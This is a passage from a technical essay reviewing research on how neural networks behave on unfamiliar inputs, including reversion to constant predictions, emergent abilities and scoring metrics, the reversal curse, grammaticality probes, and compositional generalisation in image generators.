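The measurements have some weaknesses. Kang and colleagues point out that the OOD score would be high for a test set containing only one easily recognised kind of training image, even if the network handled it well. For the Amazon reviews, they increased the shift by keeping only reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when wrong, so this selection may itself have moved the average output towards the constant.

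The identity-rule experiments only partly fit the pattern. A third of the training words had a rating of 1, so the OCS was 0.33, close to the 0.3 that Tupper and Shahriari's networks gave to YY. But the 2021 experiments used the same proportions, and the networks' average ratings were closer to 0.5 or 0, depending on the architecture.

Designers can make use of the constant prediction that networks revert to. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer, with +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that reverts to these averages will abstain. The network abstained more often as the researchers added noise to photographs of cars. Standard classifiers could not abstain, so they kept naming a class however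 evenly their probabilities were spread.

The default prediction can follow the labels of unfamiliar training examples rather than the average over the whole training set. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave the language model Llama 2 7B further training on multiple-choice questions. For questions beyond the model's knowledge, they set the label to B half the time and C the other half. On new questions also beyond its knowledge, the model's probabilities approached 50% B and 50% C. In a similar experiment with trivia questions, labelling the unfamiliar examples "I don't know" made that the default answer.

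### Why the constant appears

A layer multiplies its incoming hidden state φ by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, which doesn't depend on the input. Kang and colleagues found that, in later layers, Wφ tended to get smaller as they rotated handwritten digits or added noise to photographs, so the biases made up more of the sum.

The product can shrink even if φ doesn't. Suppose W has a single row, (1, 0). The hidden state (3, 0) gives a product of 3, but (0, 3), which has the same length, gives 0. In trained networks, the weight matrices respond mainly to a few directions, and familiar inputs produce hidden states that lie largely along them. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs produced hidden states with a smaller share of their length in those directions.

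To find out what the biases alone would produce, they set the incoming signal at a late layer to zero and ran the rest of the network. The output was close to the OCS. They observed the same trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet and in networks with and without normalisation layers. They also analysed simplified deep ReLU networks mathematically. In these networks, training drives each weight matrix towards responding to a single direction, and the training examples nearest the decision boundary determine the final bias. The bias approximates the OCS if the labels of those examples have about the same proportions as the labels of the whole training set, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

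Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. The first is adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to cause errors. Altering handwritten digits this way produced *larger* hidden states and moved the outputs away from the OCS, even though the OOD score was higher. The attack may work by pushing the hidden state in directions that the weights respond to. The second exception is the age-prediction network. Blurring a face moved the output towards the OCS, but adding speckled noise moved it away and raised the predicted age. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

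Small features aren't a reliable sign of an unfamiliar input. *Mahalanobis++* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, compared feature sizes across a range of models and found that natural photographs from outside ImageNet's classes tended to have larger features than ImageNet photographs. This doesn't strictly contradict the mechanism, since Kang and colleagues measured the product Wφ, which can be small when φ is large. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) uses the mechanism to identify which parts of a text a classifier uses, by comparing the sizes of the hidden states that different parts produce.

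Rocha and colleagues reconcile the constant predictions with the straight-line ones by distinguishing the settings. Their divergence result applies to networks that have no normalisation and output an unrestricted number. Probabilities can't exceed 1, but the logits behind them can still grow. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every pixel by 10 multiplies every logit by 10, so a margin of 1 becomes 10 and a probability of 0.73 becomes 0.99995. So the direction in which an input moves away from the training data matters as well as the distance.

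### What the output value hides

Accuracy does not distinguish a cautious constant prediction from a confident error, but log loss does. For numerical predictions, a cautious constant is not always closer to the truth. For x² on the range from −3 to 3, the constant that minimizes squared error is 3, the function's average. At x = 6 the constant is wrong by 33 and the straight line by only 9, and the line remains closer at every larger x. For the sine function, the constant did better than the network. Rocha and colleagues consider the constant more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an absurdly large one.

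Outputs near a constant can also preserve differences between inputs. If a network gives every unfamiliar cat photograph a cat probability of 0.48 and every unfamiliar dog photograph 0.46, Kang and colleagues' distance measure would show an almost complete reversion to the constant, even though the probabilities separate the cats from the dogs perfectly.

Even if the output probabilities were identical, a probe on the hidden states might still separate the inputs, as in misalignment. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) offers some evidence against this. It trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, then plotted each image by its "tangent features", which describe how small changes to the weights would change the output. The familiar digits formed separate groups, but the unseen digits 5 to 9 formed no distinct clusters. However, the plot compresses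 a great many dimensions into two, and tangent features aren't hidden states, so a linear probe might still separate the unseen digits. To settle the question, researchers would need to fit a classifier to the hidden states, as others have done with shifted images.

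## Chosen answers and probabilities in language models

In the early 2020s, several research groups reported that language models could gain an ability suddenly as they grew. The smaller models in a family scored almost zero on a task, and then a larger one did well. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called these abilities emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger models have them, so nobody can predict them by extending the trend from the smaller models. This mattered for AI safety because a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

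Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) offered another explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Perhaps the models had improved steadily, and the jump came from how researchers scored their answers.

### Exact match and steady improvement

Many of the tasks used exact match, which gives one point if every token of the answer is correct and zero otherwise. Suppose that a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L, and the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

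| Accuracy per token, p | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.98 | 67% | 0.4 |

When p rises from 0.90 to 0.98, exact match rises from 12% to 67%. When p is well below 0.90, increasing it also reduces the number of wrong tokens, but exact match barely changes. A model with p = 0.70 gets 14 of the 20 tokens right on average, yet it would answer only about one in 1,000 questions correctly. Real errors aren't independent, as the paper acknowledges, so the formula is only an approximation.

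Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked the idea on GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose abruptly with model size. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

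Both of those scores use the output value. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the researchers used the output probabilities instead. Abilities that had appeared suddenly under multiple-choice accuracy improved smoothly under the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. The researchers also created a jump on purpose in networks that read handwritten digits. These networks improved gradually with size, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they earned a point only for reading several digits in a row correctly.

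An abrupt rise in exact-match accuracy can still matter, because a sum with two wrong digits is of little use to someone who needs the correct one. But the rise alone is not evidence of an abrupt change inside the model. The paper leaves open whether some emergent abilities are real.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

Critics have questioned both the choice of tasks and the statistics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that some tasks, such as modular arithmetic and transcription into the phonetic alphabet, still show discontinuities after a change of metric. It also objects to the formula that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to flag possible emergence, which divides the total improvement by a typical step between neighbouring models. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total improvement is 85 points and the typical step is 10, which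 gives 8.5. That is below the cutoff for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared them by pretraining loss, the average log loss on the training text, instead of by size. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, accuracy stayed at about 25% until the loss fell to roughly 2.2, after which accuracy rose. The probability of the correct option followed the same pattern, so converting probabilities into chosen answers can't be the cause of the pattern.

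The Brier score did improve before that point, but it can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on one at random scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, even though both models give the correct option an average probability of 25%. A smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore show only that a model is becoming less overconfident.

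Du and colleagues found that performance improved gradually once it began to rise. Their results are good evidence that weaker models can show no sign of an ability that stronger models have, but they give much less support to the idea that the ability appears all at once.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for another reason, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They used five model families and twelve benchmarks, and followed each question through the steps of the usual calculation:

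1. Take the log-probability of the correct option among everything the model could write.
2. Convert it to a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options.
4. Give one point if the correct option has the largest share.

They then measured how strongly each quantity correlated with the computing power used in training. On one science benchmark, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions at step 1, but for only 40% at step 3. The correlation was weaker still for accuracy. Using the Brier score didn't restore the correlation, because that score also depends on the division in step 3.

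Results are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the correct one of four options has a probability of 0.4, the model answers correctly when the other three have 0.2 each and incorrectly when one of them has 0.6. Larger models tend to give more probability to both the correct option and the wrong ones. For example, the correct option might rise from 0.01 to 0.10 while a wrong one rises from 0.005 to 0.15. The correct option is then ten times as likely as before, but its share of their combined probability has dropped from 67% to 40%. So a continuous score isn't enough to make results predictable, which qualifies the advice in the 2023 paper.

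More recently, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied variation between training runs in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on numbers with 40. They repeated each experiment with 200 random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trains only one model per size can still see a jump if a smaller model happens to fail and the next larger one happens to succeed.

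The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token of each answer. It also remained in the log loss on MMLU when they reset the last layers of a small model and retrained it 80 times. But the failing runs in that experiment scored near 0%, well below guessing, because they hadn't learned to reply in the multiple-choice format, so the split there partly reflects format rather than knowledge of the subjects.

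Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked individual models through training. In one task, the model was given a list of numbers, followed by most of the same list again, and had to predict the next number. The probability of the correct number stayed very small for thousands of steps, then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model. At the same time, some of the model's attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, had begun to attend to the relevant earlier places in the list. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the earlier copy, it gained most of the ability. This links the jump in probability to a change inside the model, which no choice of metric could produce.

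Log-probabilities can reveal progress that is hard to see in ordinary probabilities. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is a hundredfold improvement, but it is invisible on most graphs of probability. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), the log-probability of the correct answer passed the midpoint of its total rise 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%. At that midpoint, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%. Watching the log-probability can therefore give developers early warning of an ability, but it doesn't show that the model can already do the task.

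Barez and colleagues conclude that metrics explain some reported cases but not others, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to tell which changes in behaviour reflect new internal mechanisms. Probabilities have proved useful for forecasting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites DataDecide, a set of experiments with 25 training corpora, in which likelihood-based scores made results on MMLU and four other benchmarks over 80% predictable using 0.01% of the target computing power.

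### Asking a model and measuring it

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, not only to the options in a test. This string probability is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens, each given the tokens before it. Linguists use it to test whether a model has learned a rule of grammar.

Researchers usually test whether a language model has learned a grammatical rule with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The two sentences have the same length and subject matter and almost the same words, so the effects of these factors largely cancel out and the difference in probability mainly reflects the rule.

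Another method is to ask the model which sentence is better. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on four tasks:

| Task | Direct measurement | Question in words |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a sentence | Probability of the true last word | Ask which word comes next, then measure the same probability |
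| Choose between two words | Compare "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the" | Ask which of the two is more likely to come next |
| Judge a single sentence | Compare the string probabilities of a minimal pair | Ask whether each sentence is good English, and compare "Yes" with "No" |
| Compare two sentences | Compare the string probabilities of a minimal pair | Show both sentences, ask which is better, and compare "1" with "2" |

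The study used three wordings for each question and six models: three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The grammar tasks used 735 minimal pairs. Measuring probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as asking the model. The exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5 model on word prediction. The two methods agreed less the further the question was from predicting the next word.

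When Hu and Levy asked questions in words, they also used output probabilities, comparing those of "Yes" and "No" instead of generating a reply. The methods differ because answering a question requires the model to process a question about a sentence and report a judgement. It may fail at that even if it follows the grammatical rule in its own writing. Hu and Levy therefore warn that a negative result from prompting doesn't show that a model lacks the rule.

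Some of the gap on single sentences probably arises because the cutoff for the questions was in the wrong place. The questions used a fixed cutoff, where "Yes" and "No" are equally likely, while the direct method only had to rank the two sentences in a pair. Accuracy on the questions rose when the models saw both sentences together, at least for models that already scored above chance. Even then, direct measurement was generally more accurate, so the cutoff can't explain the whole gap.

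Hu and Levy tested models that are now old and gave them no worked examples, so we can't infer from their figures how well a current model judges grammar when asked. The warning about negative results doesn't depend on those figures, because any question in words tests whether a model can understand and answer it, not only whether the model has learned the rule.

### Grammaticality in the hidden states

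String probabilities are much less useful for testing knowledge of grammar without minimal pairs. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake. A long, correct sentence about a key so rusty that it won't fit its keyhole is almost certainly less likely to occur. A good language model should give the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability, because it is trained to predict what people write, whether or not it is grammatical.

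Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for a separate signal in the hidden states. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and books and made damaged copies by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the copies, using the hidden state at the last token. They tested six models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They chose models that had not been trained to follow instructions, because that training changes a model's probabilities.

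The researchers chose the layer and the settings of each probe using only the artificial data. They then tested it on sentences that linguists had written or collected, whose errors are far subtler. For comparison, they used the average log-probability per token, which predicted grammaticality better than the total. Across the six models, the approximate results were:

| English test set | Score | Log-probability | Probe |
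|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, within minimal pairs | Accuracy | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, all sentences together | AUC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, separate sentences | AUC | 0.64–0.69 | 0.75–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, all sentences together | AUC | 0.52–0.54 | 0.58–0.69 |

The two BLiMP rows use the same sentences and the same log-probabilities. Within pairs, the grammatical sentence has the higher log-probability at least three times in four, but this happens only slightly more often than chance when the two sentences come from different pairs. Differences in subject matter and vocabulary then outweigh the effect of the error, and changing the cutoff can't correct for them.

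The probes were more accurate than log-probabilities on average, but not on every rule. Log-probabilities were right on about 99% of pairs like "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself", compared with 90–98% for the probes. Log-probabilities were also more accurate on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can fill in.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the probe had only learned to spot odd sentences by trying it on pairs of grammatical sentences, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The log-probabilities did substantially better than the probe on these pairs. On the grammar tests, the probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with the log-probabilities (0.09 to 0.47). Adding the log-probability to the probe's inputs did not consistently improve it.

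The English probes also worked to some extent in other languages. With the four Llama and Gemma models, the probe's AUC on Swedish was 0.68–0.83, compared with 0.62–0.66 for log-probability. On Russian, the probe's AUC was 0.58–0.65, while log-probability scored 0.44–0.47, which is worse than guessing. But on Dutch minimal pairs, log-probability was more accurate than the probe in all four models. Probes trained on the other languages transferred poorly in the one model tested, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.60.

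The probe never trained on the linguists' examples, so its success on them is stronger evidence than a good score on another set of damaged sentences would be. But the comparison favours the probe in one way, because the probe learned from tens of thousands of labelled sentences and the log-probability was used without any such training. A fairer comparison would use the same labels to correct the log-probability for sentence length and word frequency. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the probe's advantage comes from information that the output lacks and how much from a better decoder.

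Wang and colleagues also prompted the models for answers, with a few worked examples in the prompt. The probes were more accurate than these answers for every model and test set. On BLiMP, the smaller models' answers were close to guessing. As with any probe, these results don't show that the models use this information to generate text.

### The reversal curse

Sometimes the answer and its probability both point to a failure. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) further trained language models on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Some facts always appeared with the name first, others with the description first. Each set had 30 facts, each in 30 different wordings. The models then had to answer new questions in both directions.

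When trained on facts with the description first, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time if the question contained the description. If the question contained the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. For facts with the name first, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. Larger datasets, more varied wording and other training settings didn't help.

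A model can score zero on exact match even if it has partly learned the answer. If training had raised the probability of the correct name from one in a billion to one in a million, the model would still almost never have produced it. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set, using facts whose training sentences put the name first. They found no detectable difference at any model size, so changing the scoring threshold would not reveal partial learning in these results. With only 30 pairs and three training runs per size, the test could have missed a very small effect.

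The models can make the inference when the fact is in the prompt. For example, GPT-4 can work out that B is A if the prompt contains "A is B". The failure occurs when the models have to recall the fact from their weights.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, repeated the training with six newer models and added multiple-choice questions with four options. They scored open answers by how many words of the correct answer they contained. The ranges below cover all six models:

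| Training sentence | Question gives | Open answer | Multiple choice (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Description | 0.3–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Name | 5–11% | 24–28% |
| Description first | Description | 85–94% | 22–31% |

When facts put the name first, models could hardly ever produce the name from the description, but they could usually pick it from a list. So the training had left information in the weights that neither the open answers nor Berglund's comparison of probabilities would have revealed. When facts put the description first, the models could produce the name in answer to an open question, but did no better than chance at picking it from four options.

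Lin and colleagues attribute both results to the models' tendency to start from names when recalling facts. When they asked the models to write down a relevant fact before answering, between 71% and 100% of the recalled facts began with a name. If the options include "Daphne Barrington", a model can recall what it learned about her and check it against the description. This works only if training put her name first. Lin and colleagues take the success as evidence that the models understand that "A is B" and "B is A" are equivalent. The evidence seems weaker to me, because a model could succeed just by recalling the fact forwards from each option.

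The reversal curse also depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found it weaker in models that learn to fill in blanks than in models that learn to predict the next token. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. With the same total amount of computation, these models did far better on reversed questions than models trained the usual way.

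### Limits of output probabilities

A string's probability falls with every added token. If each token has a probability of 0.2, a 20-token sentence is about ten million times less probable than a 10-token sentence. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens removes most of this effect, but a correct sentence full of rare words can still score lower than an incorrect one made of common words. Minimal pairs avoid both problems only when the two versions are equally long and use equally common words.

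A model can also split its probability among different wordings of the same answer. Suppose a model is asked to name the country with the largest economy and gives "United States" a probability of 0.30, "America" 0.20, "USA" 0.15 and "China" 0.35. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.65, but the most probable reply is "China". Adding up the probabilities works when there are three wordings, but nobody can list every way to phrase a longer answer. Lettered options give each answer a single wording, but they also test whether the model can handle the format. This is one reason researchers who study factual knowledge also look at hidden states.

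Many developers don't reveal the probabilities. OpenAI, for example, stopped providing the log-probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models. Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, but 100 repetitions will usually miss an answer with a probability of one in 10,000. Berglund and colleagues had to use this method when they tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. They asked each question ten times and counted at least one correct reply as a success. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Ten replies can't show whether the correct name in the remaining cases was slightly too improbable to appear or no more probable than a random name.

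## Image generators asked for unseen combinations

Suppose researchers train an image generator on large red, large blue and small red circles, then ask it for a small blue one. The training images included both sizes and both colours, but no small blue circles. If the generator draws a small red circle, its internal representation of the request may be wrong, or the representation may be right and the layers that turn it into pixels may fail. To find out which, researchers have to examine the representation as well as the picture.

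Researchers have tested three kinds of image generator on unseen combinations. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called the latent code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that list. The latent code is the hidden state at the network's narrowest layer. Some studies use only a decoder and directly give it factors such as the position of a circle. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a conditioning vector that describes the wanted image.

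An image generator produces a picture rather than a class label, so scoring its output takes an extra step. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) uses classifiers to recognise each factor in the generated pictures. These classifiers were trained on images of every combination, including those withheld from the generator. Training a hidden-state probe on the withheld combinations would make its score hard to interpret, but it suits this task because the classifier only scores the finished picture. A classifier trained without small blue circles might mislabel a correct picture of one.

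### Codes in the wrong place

Researchers call a latent code disentangled when each of its numbers tracks one factor, such as size or colour. Such a code should make new combinations easy to generate, since the network could combine the size value for "small" with the colour value for "blue".

An early experiment seemed to confirm this. In *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019) trained variational autoencoders (VAEs), which add random noise to their codes during training, on 500,000 images of a white circle. Only the circle's position varied, and they left out a quarter of the positions, either in the middle or in a corner. They then encoded images with the circle at each point on a regular grid, including the missing positions, and plotted the codes. In networks with a standard decoder, the plotted grid was tangled. Their new decoder copies the code to every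 pixel and attaches that pixel's coordinates. In networks trained with it, the grid stayed nearly straight, even across the missing middle. They relied on the plots because rotating a good grid can reduce the usual disentanglement score to almost zero.

Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, asked whether this holds for harder combinations. To get well-disentangled codes, they gave each network two images and an instruction naming one factor. The network had to reproduce both images and also redraw the first with that factor copied from the second. They then used a regression to find which latent number tracked which factor.

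In a well-disentangled network, the codes for training images form a regular grid, for example with one row per shape and one column per position. The grid shows where the code for an unseen combination should fall. If the training images include squares on the left and other shapes on the right, the code for a square on the right should fall where the row for squares meets the column for that position. The network makes an *encoder error* if it puts the code somewhere else, and a *decoder error* if the code is in the right place but the decoder produces the wrong image.

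The table gives reconstruction errors for five tests. Each row describes the more disentangled of two Wasserstein autoencoders, close relatives of the VAE.

| Images | Left out of training | Squared error, training images | Squared error, left-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (flat shapes) | Squares in the right half | 2.0 | 45 |
| 3DShapes (an object in a room) | Pill shapes in blues and purples | 5.9 | 214 |
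| MPI3D (an object on a mechanical arm) | Cylinders in half of the arm's range | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 3DShapes | Some floor colours with some wall colours | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| MPI3D | Cylinders and spheres with a salmon background | 1.7 | 2.5 |

In the first three tests, the networks usually got the position or colour right and the shape wrong, drawing an ellipse instead of a square or a sphere instead of a pill. The codes for unseen combinations were also wrong. For dSprites and 3DShapes, they had shifted so far that they overlapped the codes for familiar combinations. The shift was milder for MPI3D. The encoder therefore made errors in all three tests. These tests reveal little about the decoder, because an ellipse is the correct output when the decoder receives the code for an ellipse.

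The encoder and decoder had been trained together, so a bad decoder might have caused the encoder's errors. Montero and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they trained a decoder on all of dSprites, froze it, and trained a new encoder with it on data without right-hand squares. The new encoder still put those squares in the wrong place. Second, they removed the decoder and trained encoders to output the true factor values. The predictions for unseen combinations again erred towards familiar ones. This is good evidence that the encoder can fail on its own.

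The verdict depends on a strict rule for reading the code, under which the training images alone determine where each combination belongs. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) applies a similar rule to animals on new backgrounds, fitting a linear readout to the seen combinations and scoring it on the unseen ones. A probe trained with labels for every combination, like those of Uselis and colleagues, is a more lenient test, because it might still pick out right-hand squares if their misplaced codes differ enough from other codes.

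In the last two rows of the table, the networks did much better, and their codes fell in the expected places. Montero and colleagues argue that this is because floor colour and wall colour affect separate pixels, so a network can learn each one independently, while shape and position jointly determine the same pixels. For example, a pixel near the edge of a square may switch from white to black if the square moves slightly or becomes a heart. The explanation fits the pattern, though the contrast is much larger for 3DShapes than for MPI3D. Performance was also uneven within these two rows, as the second 3DShapes autoencoder's error rose from 5.9 to 33 on new floor and wall colours.

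The researchers then repeated the circle experiment with the 2019 decoder. When the missing positions were in the middle, the codes again landed in the right place and the loss rose only from 116 to 158. When they were in a corner, the codes bent back towards familiar positions and the loss rose from 114 to 4,313. When the researchers used triangles and squares instead of circles and left only one of the shapes out of the missing area, the encoder failed even in the middle.

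The two studies agree about circles. With one shape and a gap in the middle of the training positions, the encoder succeeds because it only has to interpolate between the surrounding positions. That success doesn't carry over to a gap at the edge or to a second shape. Disentangled codes for the training images don't guarantee correct codes for new combinations.

### A decoder that receives the right factors

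In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether wrong codes alone explain the failures by removing the encoder and giving the decoder correct codes. Their network received two coordinates, x and y, and had to draw a Gaussian bump (a blurry spot) at that point in a 28 by 28 pixel image. The training set contained every value of x and every value of y, but no bumps in a square region in the middle or in a corner.

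The researchers supplied the coordinates in several forms. In the simplest, one input unit held x and another held y. In the "bump" code, each coordinate had its own 28 units, and the units near the correct value were the most active. All of these inputs keep x and y perfectly separate, but both convolutional and fully connected networks failed in most of the missing region, typically drawing several bumps instead of one.

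The extra bumps weren't random. They tended to share either the requested x or the requested y. Suppose the missing square covers coordinates 10 to 18 and the request is for (14, 14). The training set has bumps at (14, 9) and (14, 19), which have the right x, and at (9, 14) and (19, 14), which have the right y. The network's output resembles a blend of such images. Liang and colleagues call this superposition of training data and write it approximately as

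D(x, y) ≈ D(x, ȳ) + D(x̄, y),

where D is the decoder and x̄ and ȳ are the average codes for x and y over the training set.

They also compared how similar the network's images were to one another. Let κₓ be 1 if two requests have the same x and 0 otherwise, and define κᵧ in the same way for y. The similarities roughly followed the pattern

K = κₓ + κᵧ − κₓκᵧ,

which equals 1 if the requests match in x *or* y. For (14, 14) and (14, 5), K is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, although the two bumps should be far apart. To draw a single bump in the right place, a network has to combine the coordinates with "and". Its images look as if it had learned "or".

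To see where the separation broke down, the researchers examined each layer. They measured how the hidden state changes when x changes slightly and when y does. If J holds these two directions of change as columns, then g = JᵀJ contains their squared lengths, gₓₓ and gᵧᵧ, and their overlap, gₓᵧ. The factorisation score is

1 − |gₓᵧ| / (|gₓₓ| + |gᵧᵧ|).

The score equals 1 if the two directions are perpendicular and 0.5, its minimum, if they are identical. It generally declined gradually with depth, as did the accuracy of linear probes for x and y. A separate measure of stretching showed strong distortion in the missing region. A layer can therefore keep much of the information about both coordinates in a form that linear probes can read, while the network still draws the wrong picture.

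Liang and colleagues restored generalisation in two ways. The first was to change the architecture so that each value of x and each value of y had its own 28-by-28 grid of weights, which the later layers turned into an image. Two penalties kept the grids simple. One pushed each grid towards a few basic patterns, and the other penalised variation in those patterns between neighbouring rows or columns. The grids then developed straight bands, so that x = 14 produced a vertical stripe through the whole image, including the missing region. The network could then draw bumps even in a missing corner. Without the penalties, the network had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones. The variance penalty accounted for most of the improvement, but using both penalties gave the best result.

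The second remedy changed only the training data, adding 56 images of single stripes, one for each value of x and one for each value of y. A network trained on stripes alone drew a plus sign in the missing corner, the sum of a vertical and a horizontal stripe. When the researchers also included some ordinary bumps from outside the corner, the network learned to keep only the crossing point. With this mix, the data needed for 90% accuracy grew in proportion to the image width, rather than to the cube of the width as with bumps alone.

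When a block of positions is left out, pixels deep inside it are dark in every training image, so the network has never had to light them. This makes its failures harder to diagnose. Watters and colleagues describe their similar test as interpolation in the factors but extrapolation in the pixels. Stripes cross the missing block and light those pixels, which may account for part of the improvement. Unlit pixels can't account for all of the evidence, since the penalties helped without any new images. The problem also doesn't arise in the dSprites test, where other shapes had appeared on the right.

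Liang and colleagues acknowledge that bumps are a toy problem. The decoder may also matter in diffusion models. The experiments in *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) replaced the part that encodes the request with one that kept the factors separate. Accuracy on unseen combinations improved only slightly, and longer training didn't raise it further. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) found that generalisation could improve in a simple setting when the architecture forced each part of the image to depend only on nearby pixels and the relevant part of the request. In larger generators, however, the structure needed for new combinations may exist only in the hidden states, which would make pixel-level remedies harder to apply.

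### Small blue circles before the prompt works

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, placed at random. At regular points during training, they asked the models for small blue circles and used separate classifiers to judge the size and colour of the results.

They describe the models' progress in a *concept space*, which has one axis for each factor. Here one axis runs from red to blue and the other from large to small, so the four kinds of circle sit at the corners of a square. The classifiers' average probabilities give the position of the generated images. As training continues, this position traces a path, which should end at the corner for small blue circles.

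The path depends on what the researchers call *concept signal*. If G is the process that turns a list of factor values z into an image, the signal for factor i is

σᵢ = |∂G/∂zᵢ|,

or how much the image changes when that factor changes. A strong red (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and a strong blue (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) differ four times as much as a dull red (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and a dull blue (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), so colour has a stronger signal in the first case. Models learned factors with stronger signals in fewer steps. If size had the stronger signal, a request for small blue circles at first produced small red ones. Park and colleagues call this concept memorisation, because the output stays close to a kind of image from the training set. Later, the path turned sharply towards the correct corner.

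They suspected that the model could already combine the factors at the turn, even though an ordinary request still failed. To test this, they took saved copies of the model from different points in training and tried two ways of strengthening the request:

- *Latent intervention.* They changed the conditioning vector h inside the network to h + αh_blue − βh_large. Here h_blue and h_large are the parts of h that point in the directions for blue and large, and α and β set the strength of the change.
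- *Overprompting.* They asked for a more extreme blue than the training images contained. If blue in training was around (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), they might ask for (0.15, 0.15, 0.85).

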